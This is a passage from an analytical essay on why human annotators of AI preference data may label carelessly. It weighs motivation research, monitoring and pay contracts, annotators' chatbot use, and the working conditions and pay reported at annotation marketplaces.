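Two experiments by Nathalie Houlfort and colleagues (2002), which Gear describes, support the distinction. Rewards for performance did not reduce people's sense of having options, but did make them feel more pressured. Yet their interest did not fall, and among schoolchildren it rose, which does not fit well with a theory in which pressure causes the loss of interest.

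Deci's side has the better evidence on pay for each finished task, since Lehtivuori also found a clear loss of free-choice interest two decades later. The behaviourists' case is strongest for rewards tied to clear standards that people can meet. But they also found harm when people got less than the full reward, so they would not expect frequent rejections to be good for annotators' interest.

### What incentives do to performance

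Even if pay weakens interest, that may not matter to a marketplace as long as the work improves. An influential 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues found that financial incentives do improve work, at least in quantity. *The Effects of Incentives on Workplace Performance* (Condly, Clark and Stolovitch, 2003) reports that the meta-analysis covered 47 studies of adults and found that financial incentives had a correlation of 0.34 with the quantity of work, equivalent to a 12% increase, and 0.08 with its quality, equivalent to 3%.

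However, a widely cited 2010 meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues reported that incentives slightly harmed performance in interesting tasks (*d* = −0.13). In *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?*, Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022) calculated that the 1998 analysis implied an effect of +0.79 for such tasks. They combined the studies behind both results with others and found that incentives helped about equally in interesting tasks (+0.58) and uninteresting ones (+0.52).

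If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an incentive would outperform one without it about 66% of the time in an interesting task and 64% in a dull one. If crowding out cancelled much of the benefit of money, incentives should have helped less in the interesting tasks than in the dull ones. The benefit also persisted across different sizes of incentive and degrees of autonomy. But it was smaller when researchers measured the quality of performance, especially in interesting tasks.

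That exception matters for preference labels because extra labels are a poor substitute for careful ones. Suppose an annotator judges a share *c* of items properly and picks at random on the rest. The random picks split evenly between the two answers on average, so they shrink any real difference in preference to *c* times its true size. The number of labels needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so *n* of these labels are only about as informative as *n* × *c*² careful ones.

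The annotator in the earlier example sped up from 20 comparisons an hour, with 90% judged properly, to 30 with 70%. By this measure, an hour's work fell in value from the equivalent of 16.2 careful labels to 14.7. To make up the difference at 70%, the annotator would have to complete about 33 comparisons an hour, and under per-task pay the buyer would pay for all of them. If the careless picks favour the longer answer instead of being random, more labels won't help, because the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

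Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, similarly found that intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality and incentives were the better predictor of quantity when they analysed the two together. They pooled 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering 212,468 people. Correlations between intrinsic motivation and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, and intrinsic motivation remained important when people also had incentives.

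Intrinsic motivation also predicted performance less well when incentives depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues compare this to crowding out, but the correlation could weaken without anyone losing interest. If a bonus makes everyone work hard, bored people perform more like interested ones, and interest explains less of the difference in their performance. An accuracy bonus might improve labels in this way, by making bored annotators work harder. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people may become interested in things they are good at.

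Not all reviews find that incentives improve quality less than quantity. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found that individual incentives improved measures of quality (*g* = 0.39, on a scale much like *d*) more than measures of quantity (0.28). The benefit was smaller in less complex tasks (0.19). The reviews may conflict partly because the incentives rewarded different things. A bonus for accuracy and a fee per item could have opposite effects on accuracy, so an average over both would depend on how many experiments used each.

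### Correcting for publication bias

Researchers and journals tend to favour positive, statistically significant results, so the average published effect is often too large. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) looked for this bias in 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. They converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures the link between incentives and performance after allowing for other variables in the study.

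The positive estimates show clear signs of selection. Of the 33 closest to the usual threshold for statistical significance, 29 fell just above it and only 4 just below. Without selection, the two numbers should have been about equal.

An imprecise study needs a large effect to reach significance, so selection makes imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones. Cala and colleagues corrected for this bias by using the trend across studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This reduced the average correlation from 0.046 to about 0.02. After they also allowed for differences in how researchers ran the experiments, the estimate was 0.07 for laboratory experiments and −0.009 for field experiments. The interval around the field estimate runs from −0.080 to 0.063, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

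Cala and colleagues found that incentives had negligible effects on performance in both dull and interesting tasks, and that the size of the rewards made no difference. This is a problem for economists, whose standard models predict that incentives will improve performance. It is also a problem for psychologists who believe in crowding out, because they expect incentives to work better in dull tasks than in interesting ones.

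They offer several possible explanations. Some people may enjoy tasks that researchers classify as dull, so payment could crowd out interest in both dull and interesting tasks. Thinking about the reward may distract people from the work. Or the experiments may have been too weak to detect a benefit. In *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed 82 related papers and found a median of only 15 people per condition. Their own field test favoured the economic model over crowding out.

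These results differ greatly from those of Kim and colleagues. Cala and colleagues point out that 83% of the estimates in Kim and colleagues' analysis came from laboratories, compared with 23% of their own, and that none of the psychological meta-analyses had corrected for publication bias. The laboratory setting cannot fully explain the difference. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14, far below 0.58. Kim and colleagues' figures are therefore probably too high, though it is unclear by how much.

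Cala and colleagues' result may also be a poor guide to annotation, because only 147 of the estimates concern performance at work. The rest come from school grades, games and charitable behaviour such as giving blood. Their analysis agrees with Garbers and Konradt's on quality, with a correlation of 0.052 for quality and −0.007 for quantity, but neither figure is reliably different from zero.

In about three-quarters of the estimates, everyone in the experiment also received some money, often a fee for showing up. The near-zero average therefore mostly reflects the effect of an extra incentive on people who were already getting paid something. Marketplaces can't conclude from it that annotators would work as well without pay.

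### How performance can rise while interest falls

The experiments on interest mostly measure what people do after a reward has ended, whereas those on performance measure what they do while they can still earn it. The two groups of experiments also use different activities. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a comparison of the psychological and economic literatures, reports that nearly all the experiments on undermining studied persistence in simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing.

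Suppose an annotator judges 60% of items correctly without a bonus. An accuracy bonus raises this to 85% but weakens the annotator's interest, so the share drops to 50% when the bonus ends. Someone studying performance would report a gain of 25 percentage points, someone studying interest would report a loss of 10, and both would be right. If the bonus lasted four months and the annotator's interest never recovered, the annotator would have to work at the same pace for another ten months before the loss cancelled the gain.

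To show that pay leaves developers with worse labels overall, researchers would have to measure care while annotators are still earning. They could randomly assign annotators to per-task pay or a fixed wage with the same average earnings, then follow them for several months and track who leaves. Experts would judge a sample of each annotator's labels, including items the annotators knew no reviewer would check. Per-task pay would be worse overall if it produced a smaller amount of useful information per dollar than the fixed wage, even after counting the extra labels.

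The researchers would also have to show that lost interest was the cause. If it was, care should decline gradually, mainly among annotators who enjoyed the work at first, and only after their interest began to fall. If bored annotators took the same shortcuts from the first day, the reward for speed would be enough to explain them. Such an experiment would need about 400 annotators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two forms of pay.

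## The case that the problem is effort nobody can observe

Such an experiment would need experts to judge which labels an annotator had made with care, and for many preference comparisons they could not. Two people can read the same pair of answers closely and prefer different ones, and a third person who picks an answer without reading either will still agree with one of them.

Economists use the term moral hazard when one party pays for effort it cannot see, so the other can do less without bearing the full consequences. On this view, annotators can be careless without having lost interest in the work, because skimping saves time and they rarely lose anything by it. The remedy is to find more informative checks and tie pay to the results.

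Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this problem mathematically for preference labels. They expect annotators whom nobody monitors to drift towards labelling at random to save effort. They do not accuse annotators of bad faith, and they accept that some poor labels come from exhaustion or a lack of expertise.

### What random labels do to a reward model

In their model, an annotator judges each item properly with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin, so η measures care. If a share *p* of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B, the share of labels favouring A is η*p* + (1 − η)/2.

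Suppose 80% of careful people would prefer A, and annotators judge 70% of items properly and flip a coin for the rest. The proper judgements contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the coin flips contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 71% of the labels favour A.

| | Full care (η = 1) | Partial care (η = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour A | 80% | 71% |
| Gap between the two answers' scores | 1.39 | 0.90 |
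| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 59% |
| Labels needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio | 100 | about 260 |

The second row assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a common form of reward model in which the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that people prefer the first. Odds of 80 to 20 give a gap of 1.39, and odds of 71 to 29 give 0.90. Two annotators agree when both choose A or both choose B, which happens 68% of the time with full care (0.8² + 0.2²). If both guessed at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

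The last row is worse than the earlier rule of thumb predicts. Under that rule, the value of labels falls with the square of care, which would put the number of labels at about 200. The rule works well for closely matched answers, but when people clearly prefer one answer, coin flips also make the labels more variable.

A buyer who sees that 71% of labels favour A cannot tell whether the annotators were careful, because fully careful annotators would produce the same figure for a pair on which only 71% of people preferred A.

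Random labels do not change which answer scores higher, but they shrink the gap in scores proportionally more when the preference is strong. If 99% of careful people would reject an answer because it gives a dangerous dose, the gap should be 4.6. With η at 0.7, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.7. The true gap is more than three times the one in the first example, but the learned gap is less than twice as large.

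### Shortcuts that bias the labels

An annotator in a hurry is more likely to follow a simple rule than to choose at random. Suppose the annotators in the example choose the longer answer whenever they don't judge an item properly. Then 86% of labels favour A if it is the longer answer, but only 56% do if it is the shorter one. If the annotators judge fewer than 62.5% of items properly, most labels will favour a longer B, even though four in five careful people prefer A.

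Extra labels can average out the noise from annotators who choose at random, but they cannot correct the bias from annotators who all follow the same rule, such as picking the longer answer. Distress at disturbing material may also bias labels, but researchers have studied the effect of length far more.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) estimates how many of people's choices a preference for length could reproduce. A language model that followed such a rule matched 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a website whose visitors compare chatbots without pay, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, a dataset from paid participants. Guessing would match 50%. If length had nothing to do with quality, annotators would have to choose by length on about 15% of items to produce these figures. The two figures are too close to suggest that pay makes people rely more on length, though the groups differed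 in other ways.

Other evidence points to a small effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in human preferences as consistent but modest. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, annotators favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. They showed no significant preference for either position. Annotators who always chose the longer answer, or always clicked the first, would not have produced this pattern.

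Even a modest bias could matter in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to be weaker on the qualities most important for safety.

However, a preference for longer answers does not prove that annotators are careless. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often have good reason to favour a thorough explanation over a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail.

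*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that annotators mostly follow a length rule. In its main comparisons, the longer answer was the better one 99.3% of the time, so an annotator who always chose the longer answer would have been right almost every time. The human annotators chose the better answer only 66.9% of the time. Some may have guessed or honestly disagreed about quality, but most of their mistakes cannot have come from picking the longer answer.

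### How a buyer can check for care

The usual check is to have an expert judge a sample of an annotator's items and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test could do, even if the expert knew what share of people preferred each answer. On three of the four datasets, it would take 100 to 500 items to assess one annotator reliably, because most of the comparisons were close. If each annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the expert would have to review a few hundred of them per annotator. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

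One proposal is to give annotators some items twice and check whether they make the same choice. Someone who flips a coin will match their earlier choice half the time, while a careful person nearly always will, even if their taste is unusual.

Checking whether annotators repeat their own answers can take far fewer items than checking whether they agree with an expert. Suppose careful people, including the expert, split 80 to 20 on each item. A fully careful annotator will agree with the expert 68% of the time, and one who judges only 70% of items properly will agree 63% of the time. A test that passes the first annotator 80% of the time and the second only 5% of the time would need nearly 500 items. If careful people repeat their own choices 99% of the time, the second annotator will do so 84% of the time, and about 20 repeated items will be enough for the same test.

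This result depends on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will be perfectly consistent and look like the most careful annotator on the project. Annotators may also recognise a 1,000-word item they have already labelled and copy their earlier choice.

Golden questions can catch an annotator who simply picks the longer answer, if the shorter one is clearly right. Crowdwork platforms have long used them. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes how platforms gave workers an entry quiz of golden questions, then hid more of them among the ordinary items. The platforms typically threw out all the work of anyone who scored badly and had other people redo it, which took more time and money.

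Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a golden question for preference labels needs an almost certain answer and should look like any other item. Many items don't have an almost certain answer. In one of their examples, the annotator compares two similar answers to "What is the history of the bed?", and either choice is reasonable.

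They choose golden questions by selecting the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the tenth of items where it was most confident. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, since a smaller set is easier for annotators to exploit.

But golden questions have to be easy, so a glance may be enough to answer them. Getting them all right is weak evidence that an annotator reads carefully when comparing two good answers that differ in one important detail.

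### Tying pay to the checks

Both papers by Liu's group model annotation as a game in which the company first announces how pay will depend on the checks, and the annotator then chooses the level of care that best balances money against effort. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a test. A linear contract pays a little more for each check the annotator passes. Mindrift's rule of paying only for accepted tasks resembles a linear contract, whereas losing access to a project for scoring below a minimum is more like a binary one.

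Under a binary contract, annotators have a reason to aim just above the pass mark. Suppose a company sets 100 golden questions and pays a bonus for at least 80 correct answers. Someone who judges 60% of items properly and guesses the rest will get 80 right on average. Someone who judges 70% properly has about a 93% chance of the bonus, and someone who judges 80% properly is almost certain to earn it, so they gain very little from extra care.

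More questions make the test more precise, so annotators can aim closer to the pass mark. With 1,000 golden questions and the same pass mark of 80%, an annotator who judges only 64% of items properly has about a 95% chance of earning the bonus.

The company can raise the pass mark until annotators who aim just above it are as careful as it wants. Some of them will then fail through bad luck, and those who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept that chance. In the model, this extra pay is the company's loss from not being able to see how careful annotators are.

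Liu and colleagues proved that as the number of checked items, *n*, grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the best binary contract and to 1/*n* under the best linear contract. No contract can make it shrink faster than 1/*n*. At these rates, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter of its size under a linear contract but only to about 44% under a binary one. A company that pays bonuses can also reduce the loss under either contract by choosing more informative checks.

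These rates apply when there are many checks, so they do not establish which contract is better with only 20. The model also holds the number of items fixed, so it leaves out the temptation to label more of them under per-task pay. And it assumes that annotators dislike risk. If they cared only about their average pay, a steep enough linear contract would remove the loss entirely, even with a single check.

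Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment on golden questions with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like the other pairs. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone received a base payment, plus a 50% bonus if they got both golden questions right.

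Among people who saw the realistic golden questions, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the ordinary items and those who failed on 81.1%. For the questions with an instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The researchers concluded that realistic questions are better at identifying careful annotators. This is plausible, but realistic questions widened the gap between those who passed and those who failed by only about 4 percentage points, or 0.3 of an item out of seven, which could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

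They also suggest that realistic questions influence people's behavior more. Comparing those who passed with those who failed cannot establish this, because those who passed may already have been more careful.

The experiment also cannot test for crowding out, because both groups could earn the bonus. Testing for that would require a group with no bonus, which some of the other experiments on crowdworkers included.

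### What a failed check has to cost

The annotator in the earlier example earns $5 for a ten-minute comparison and can save $1 worth of time by skimming it. If 5% of items are golden questions and a guess gets half of them wrong, a skimmed item leads to a failed check 2.5% of the time. To deter an annotator who cares only about money, each failure must cost them at least $1 ÷ 0.025, or $40.

If losing the $5 fee were the only penalty, 40% of items would have to be golden questions, and the buyer would be paying for many answers it already had. A marketplace could instead remove the annotator from the project. This works if staying is worth at least $40 more to the annotator than their next-best option, but a project that may close tomorrow might not be worth that much.

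When annotators are interested in the work, a smaller penalty is enough to keep them careful. If an annotator would give up $0.60 to judge an item properly, the expected penalty has to cover only the remaining $0.40, and the penalty for a failed check has to be $16. If monitoring halves the value they place on care, to $0.30, that penalty rises to $28. In this example, the checks still work despite crowding out, but the penalty has to be 75% larger.

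Weak monitoring can be worse than none. Suppose skimming an item saves an annotator $0.50, and they value being careful at $0.60. Without monitoring, they will read both answers. Now suppose monitoring reduces the value they place on care to $0.30, and a failed check costs them $5. The expected penalty adds only about $0.13, for a total of about $0.43, so they will skim. They would read both answers again only if a failed check cost at least $8.

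Self-determination theorists would say that interested people provide some care for its own sake, and that surveillance may reduce that care because it feels controlling. This cannot happen in Liu and colleagues' model of contracts, because they assume that more care is always a burden to the annotator.

### Whether monitoring makes people less willing to try

The best-known evidence for this objection is an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. One participant played a worker and another played an employer. The worker chose an effort level of up to 120, which was the amount of money the worker gave up to benefit the employer. Before the worker chose, the employer could either set a minimum of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the version of the game, or leave the choice free.

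Falk and Kosfeld (2006, *The Hidden Costs of Control*) report that most workers put in less effort when the employer imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Employers earned significantly more by setting no minimum than by setting one of 5 or 10, but not significantly more than by setting one of 20. Weak controls therefore did the most harm, as in the example of the $5 penalty.

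*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) found a smaller problem when it repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Many workers again reduced their effort under control, but usually not by enough to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee regardless of their choices, and the harm from control did outweigh the benefit. People may therefore resent control more when acting on that resentment doesn't reduce their earnings, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask annotators how monitoring would affect their work.

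Annotators also work remotely, for people they will never meet. The economist Bruno Frey argued that control does less harm in distant working relationships because there is less goodwill to lose. To test this, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, had people play a similar game either online or in a laboratory. Control increased effort in both settings but was more effective online. Employers earned most by choosing the strictest control available.

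The same article describes an earlier experiment that was closer to using golden questions. David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval (2008) had people do a real task while an employer chose how likely an audit was. Overall, audits did more to discipline workers than to discourage them. Tighter monitoring reduced effort only when the employer and worker had met face to face and continued to work together.

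*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* reports a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households and finds little sign that control had harmful effects. Workers responded to generosity, but they worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did.

This evidence makes it unlikely that checks usually do more harm than good among anonymous online workers. But in the games that followed Falk and Kosfeld's design, employers could see exactly how much effort workers made, and workers could not go below the minimum. Golden questions cover only a small part of an annotator's work. If monitoring makes annotators less willing to take care, their work is most likely to suffer on the ordinary items, where the marketplace has no known answers to check against.

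Checks do not have to feel controlling, either. Informative feedback can increase interest, so a marketplace could explain the error after each failed golden question. If these explanations raised the value annotators place on care from $0.60 to $0.80, a failed check in the earlier example would need to cost only $8.

An explanation also reveals which item was the golden question, so annotators can warn one another about it. A marketplace will have to keep replacing its checks to keep them informative. Repeated items are less useful for feedback, because they can show that an annotator was inconsistent but not which of the two choices was better.

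### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator can also paste an item into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's choice and reasons. Requiring a written explanation used to make skimming harder because the annotator had to invent a plausible one, but a chatbot can write one in seconds.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at recognising the signs.

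That survey counts researchers who noticed the problem, so it doesn't show how many workers caused it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. A 2023 estimate put the share of crowdworkers who relied on them for writing at 30–40%. These figures are for general crowdworkers, and the rate among preference annotators could be quite different. Marketplaces such as Mercor ban unauthorised AI tools and monitor their workers, but a chatbot also saves annotators more work when every item requires them to read several paragraphs and write an explanation.

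People can find chatbots convenient even when they are not bored or badly paid. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey about chatbot use, though the instructions did not forbid it.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish people's own answers from those written with a chatbot's help. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 28 mentioned a writing style typical of AI, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion, and only five had used automated detectors.

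The checks that catch random answers are poorly suited to catching annotators who use a chatbot. A chatbot may well give the same answer twice, so its answers could pass a test based on repeated items. Filtering by agreement will not help if several annotators use the same chatbot. Golden questions chosen because a reward model is confident about them are probably the easiest for a chatbot to answer correctly.

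Suppose using a chatbot saves an annotator $3 worth of time on the $5 comparison, and the chatbot gets 10% of golden questions wrong. If 5% of items are golden, an annotator who uses the chatbot has a 0.5% chance of failing a check on each item, so the penalty for failing would have to be $600 to deter someone who cares only about money. Interest would not help much at the values used earlier. An annotator willing to give up $0.60 to judge an item properly would still gain $2.40 by using the chatbot. Marketplaces could therefore face this problem even if pay had never weakened anyone's interest.

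## The case that working conditions decide the quality of labels

In Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, a retail expert describes how she came to use chatbots at work. Her job was to write requests that would make a model fail. Her target time for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her hours, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for a problem they could not solve, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

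Economists would call this moral hazard. Labour researchers, unions and many annotators would ask who set the target times. They blame careless labels on insecure, opaque and often badly paid work. They don't object to pay itself, and generally want more of it.

Poor working conditions could harm labels even if annotators want to be careful, because they may lack the time or training. Those who have enough of both may still feel cheated and do only enough to pass the checks. Annotators complain a lot about time and training, while economists have mostly studied how people respond to fair or unfair pay.

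### What annotators earn

Pay for similar work varies widely between marketplaces. The job board AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* from the marketplaces' public listings. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 of those listings stated an hourly rate. Among jobs open to US residents, the median rate for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. For red teaming and safety work, the median ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

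Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work annotators get. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that Mercor and similar platforms recruit professionals for $100 an hour or more. According to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or an hour and 20 minutes of work at $100 an hour. Many contractors must therefore be working short hours or earning much less than the advertised rates.

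The lowest rates have been far below any on the American job boards. A TIME investigation cited by UCLA Anderson Review found that outsourced workers in Kenya typically earned less than $2 an hour to remove offensive content from text for ChatGPT.

### What American data workers report

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents included search-quality raters, AI trainers and people who evaluate chatbots' answers. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year.

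| Condition | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Waiting for tasks | 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% more than eight; only 30% received pay for time without tasks |
| Training and tests | 26% received no pay for training, and 53% none for qualifying tests |
| Preparation | 46% got tasks beyond their training several times a week or more |
| Evaluation | 14% found the metrics completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
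| Time limits | 69% had to meet average times, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short for accurate work |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced one, and 88% of those received no pay while it lasted |

Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

The survey probably overstates how common these problems are. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, where those with grievances were more likely to see and answer it. Most respondents also had a different kind of job from Mercor's contractors. About four in five were employees, and Telus and GlobalLogic were among the largest employers. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Telus, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver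 a service, from crowdwork platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI, where large pools of online workers take on separate tasks or projects.

Employees can face much the same incentives as contractors, however, because a cap on the paid time for each task turns an hourly wage into a fee per task. One Telus worker had five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours, and said that any extra minutes would go unpaid.

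Some employers also ask for speed directly. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said that when raters didn't know something, they were told to ask Google's chatbot, Gemini, instead of doing their own research, because the company wanted as many data points as possible. If a buyer finds chatbot answers among its labels, the annotators may have been following instructions rather than cheating.

A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker could appeal, but managers often suggested doing more good tasks to raise the average score instead. This gave the worker more labelling to do and left the reviewer's possible mistake in the buyer's data.

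### Professionals on short projects

Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, many of them professionals. One, whom he calls Katya, was a former freelance journalist who had struggled to find stable work. On her first Mercor project, she wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made an answer good. She had fun with the models, thought the pay was very good and said it was "like having a real job". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical, but she also had to make the model fail in the same amount of time, and it paid $8 an hour less.

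Katya's first project suggests that people can enjoy annotation while earning good money for it, but two days is too short to show whether her interest would have lasted. She complained about losing the income she had planned to spend on rent.

The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay featured on Longreads that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. On Surge AI's platform, workers may learn that they have lost their job only when they log in and find no tasks.

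Some of this instability comes from the way developers build models. A developer whose model is weak in chemistry might order data from chemists, then pause the work to see whether the data helps. If the developer then asks for slightly different data, each task may take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, so the vendor cuts pay or demands faster work. Vendors themselves often get little warning of these changes.

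Mercor told Dzieza that this kind of contract work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In response to Fowler's essay, the company said it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

Neither reply explains how an annotator can challenge a removal. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's MTurk, said the platform justifies its silence about suspensions as a precaution against scammers. Explaining a suspension can help an honest worker improve, but it can also help a dishonest one avoid detection. That is a reason to limit what the platform reveals about its checks, but a person could still review the worker's case. One Outlier worker was suspended without pay for three months until a manager stepped in, and never learned why.

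### Fairness and reciprocity

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1982 that employment is partly an exchange of gifts. Employers pay more than they have to, and in return workers work harder than their jobs require. By the same logic, workers who feel their employer has treated them unfairly will put in less effort.

This gives annotators another possible reason to be careful when nobody is checking. Someone comparing two answers about a medicine might look up the correct dose, even if they earned slightly less, because they were curious, or because the company had treated them well and they wanted to do good work in return. If the company stopped paying for training, it could lose that goodwill even if the work stayed just as interesting.

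What co-workers earn may also affect whether pay seems fair. The Nation (2025) reported that subcontractors at GlobalLogic made about two-thirds of their co-workers' wages after staffing agencies took a cut.

Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3+1 > 4*, tested whether generous pay makes people work harder on oDesk, an online labour market. They invited 540 randomly chosen data-entry workers to a one-off job typing as many words as possible from distorted images in four hours. They offered some people $3 an hour and others $4. A third group accepted $3 and then learned, before starting, that the budget was bigger than expected and they would get $4. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

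The final analysis covered 230 people. Those who received the surprise raise typed 146 more words correctly than either of the other groups, an increase of 20%, and they stayed ahead for the whole four hours. Those who had expected $4 from the start did no more than those paid $3. Because the surprise raise increased wages by a third, each correct word cost about 11% more than it did at $3.

Reciprocity explains why these people worked harder, whereas cognitive evaluation theory does not, because it predicts that an unexpected reward will leave interest unchanged. But the ratio of correct to incorrect entries stayed the same, which suggests that the raise increased effort without increasing care. If annotators responded in the same way, they would produce a fifth more labels, with the same proportion of careless ones. Typing a word from an image leaves less room for shortcuts than comparing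 two long answers, though, so a change in care would have been harder to see.

The experiment is a poor test of what happens when people feel underpaid, because even $3 was about twice what these workers had typically earned before. Gilchrist and colleagues cite a study by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette in which raises increased effort only when employees considered their original wage unfairly low. If annotators respond the same way, fairer pay would raise effort most among the lowest paid, and might have little effect on a lawyer who already earns $300 an hour.

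Other evidence casts doubt on reciprocity. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, workers responded little to unexpected gifts from their employer, whether positive or negative, but worked substantially harder when their work mattered to the employer. Marketplaces make little use of this motive, since they usually hide the client's name and often the purpose of the work.

### Whether bad conditions lead to bad labels

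There is good evidence that these conditions harm workers. In the union's survey, 86% of workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The evidence that the conditions harm labels is much weaker. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers whether they had enough time to be accurate, but did not measure their accuracy. One fact checker guessed, without data, that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work.

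In 2023, Google's search raters won a pay rise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. More accurate ratings after the rise would have been better evidence for the union's case, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't compare accuracy before and after it.

Workers in bad conditions can also keep up the quality of their labels by working unpaid. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris was so worried about losing his place at Mercor that he turned off the time tracker while he read instructions. When he went over the target time, he kept working for free. His work may have been as careful as anyone's, but the unpaid minutes did not appear in Mercor's records, which would have made the target look more realistic than it was.

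The argument that bad conditions produce bad labels is most convincing for time limits, because there it does not depend on annotators' motives. The comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected contain about 1,000 words each. Reading one takes just over four minutes at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a text the length of an essay. An annotator who had five minutes for one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons would have less than a minute after reading it to check the facts, choose an answer and explain the choice, and neither interest in the work nor an accuracy bonus would make much difference.

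Annotators can avoid rushing by turning tasks down. More than 60% of workers in the survey skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time allowed was too short. This may protect their own accuracy, but the longest and hardest items could then go to the people most willing to rush, and a buyer who looks only at average accuracy might not notice.

Marketplaces could test the effect of time limits fairly easily by giving randomly chosen annotators ten minutes per item instead of five, at the same hourly wage, and having experts check the labels. If bored annotators improved as much as interested ones, the time limit would be a better explanation for careless labels than lost interest.

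### Where self-determination theory agrees and disagrees

Many of these complaints fit self-determination theory. Annotators who can't find out how a company judges their work will struggle to feel competent, and those who get questions from their software whenever they stop typing have little autonomy. One GlobalLogic worker became skilled at evaluating a model's answers and enjoyed it, but then her tasks changed without warning. She now does different work each day, most of it unrelated to what she had learned. A union organiser would blame poor management for the same events that a psychologist would attribute to a loss of competence and autonomy.

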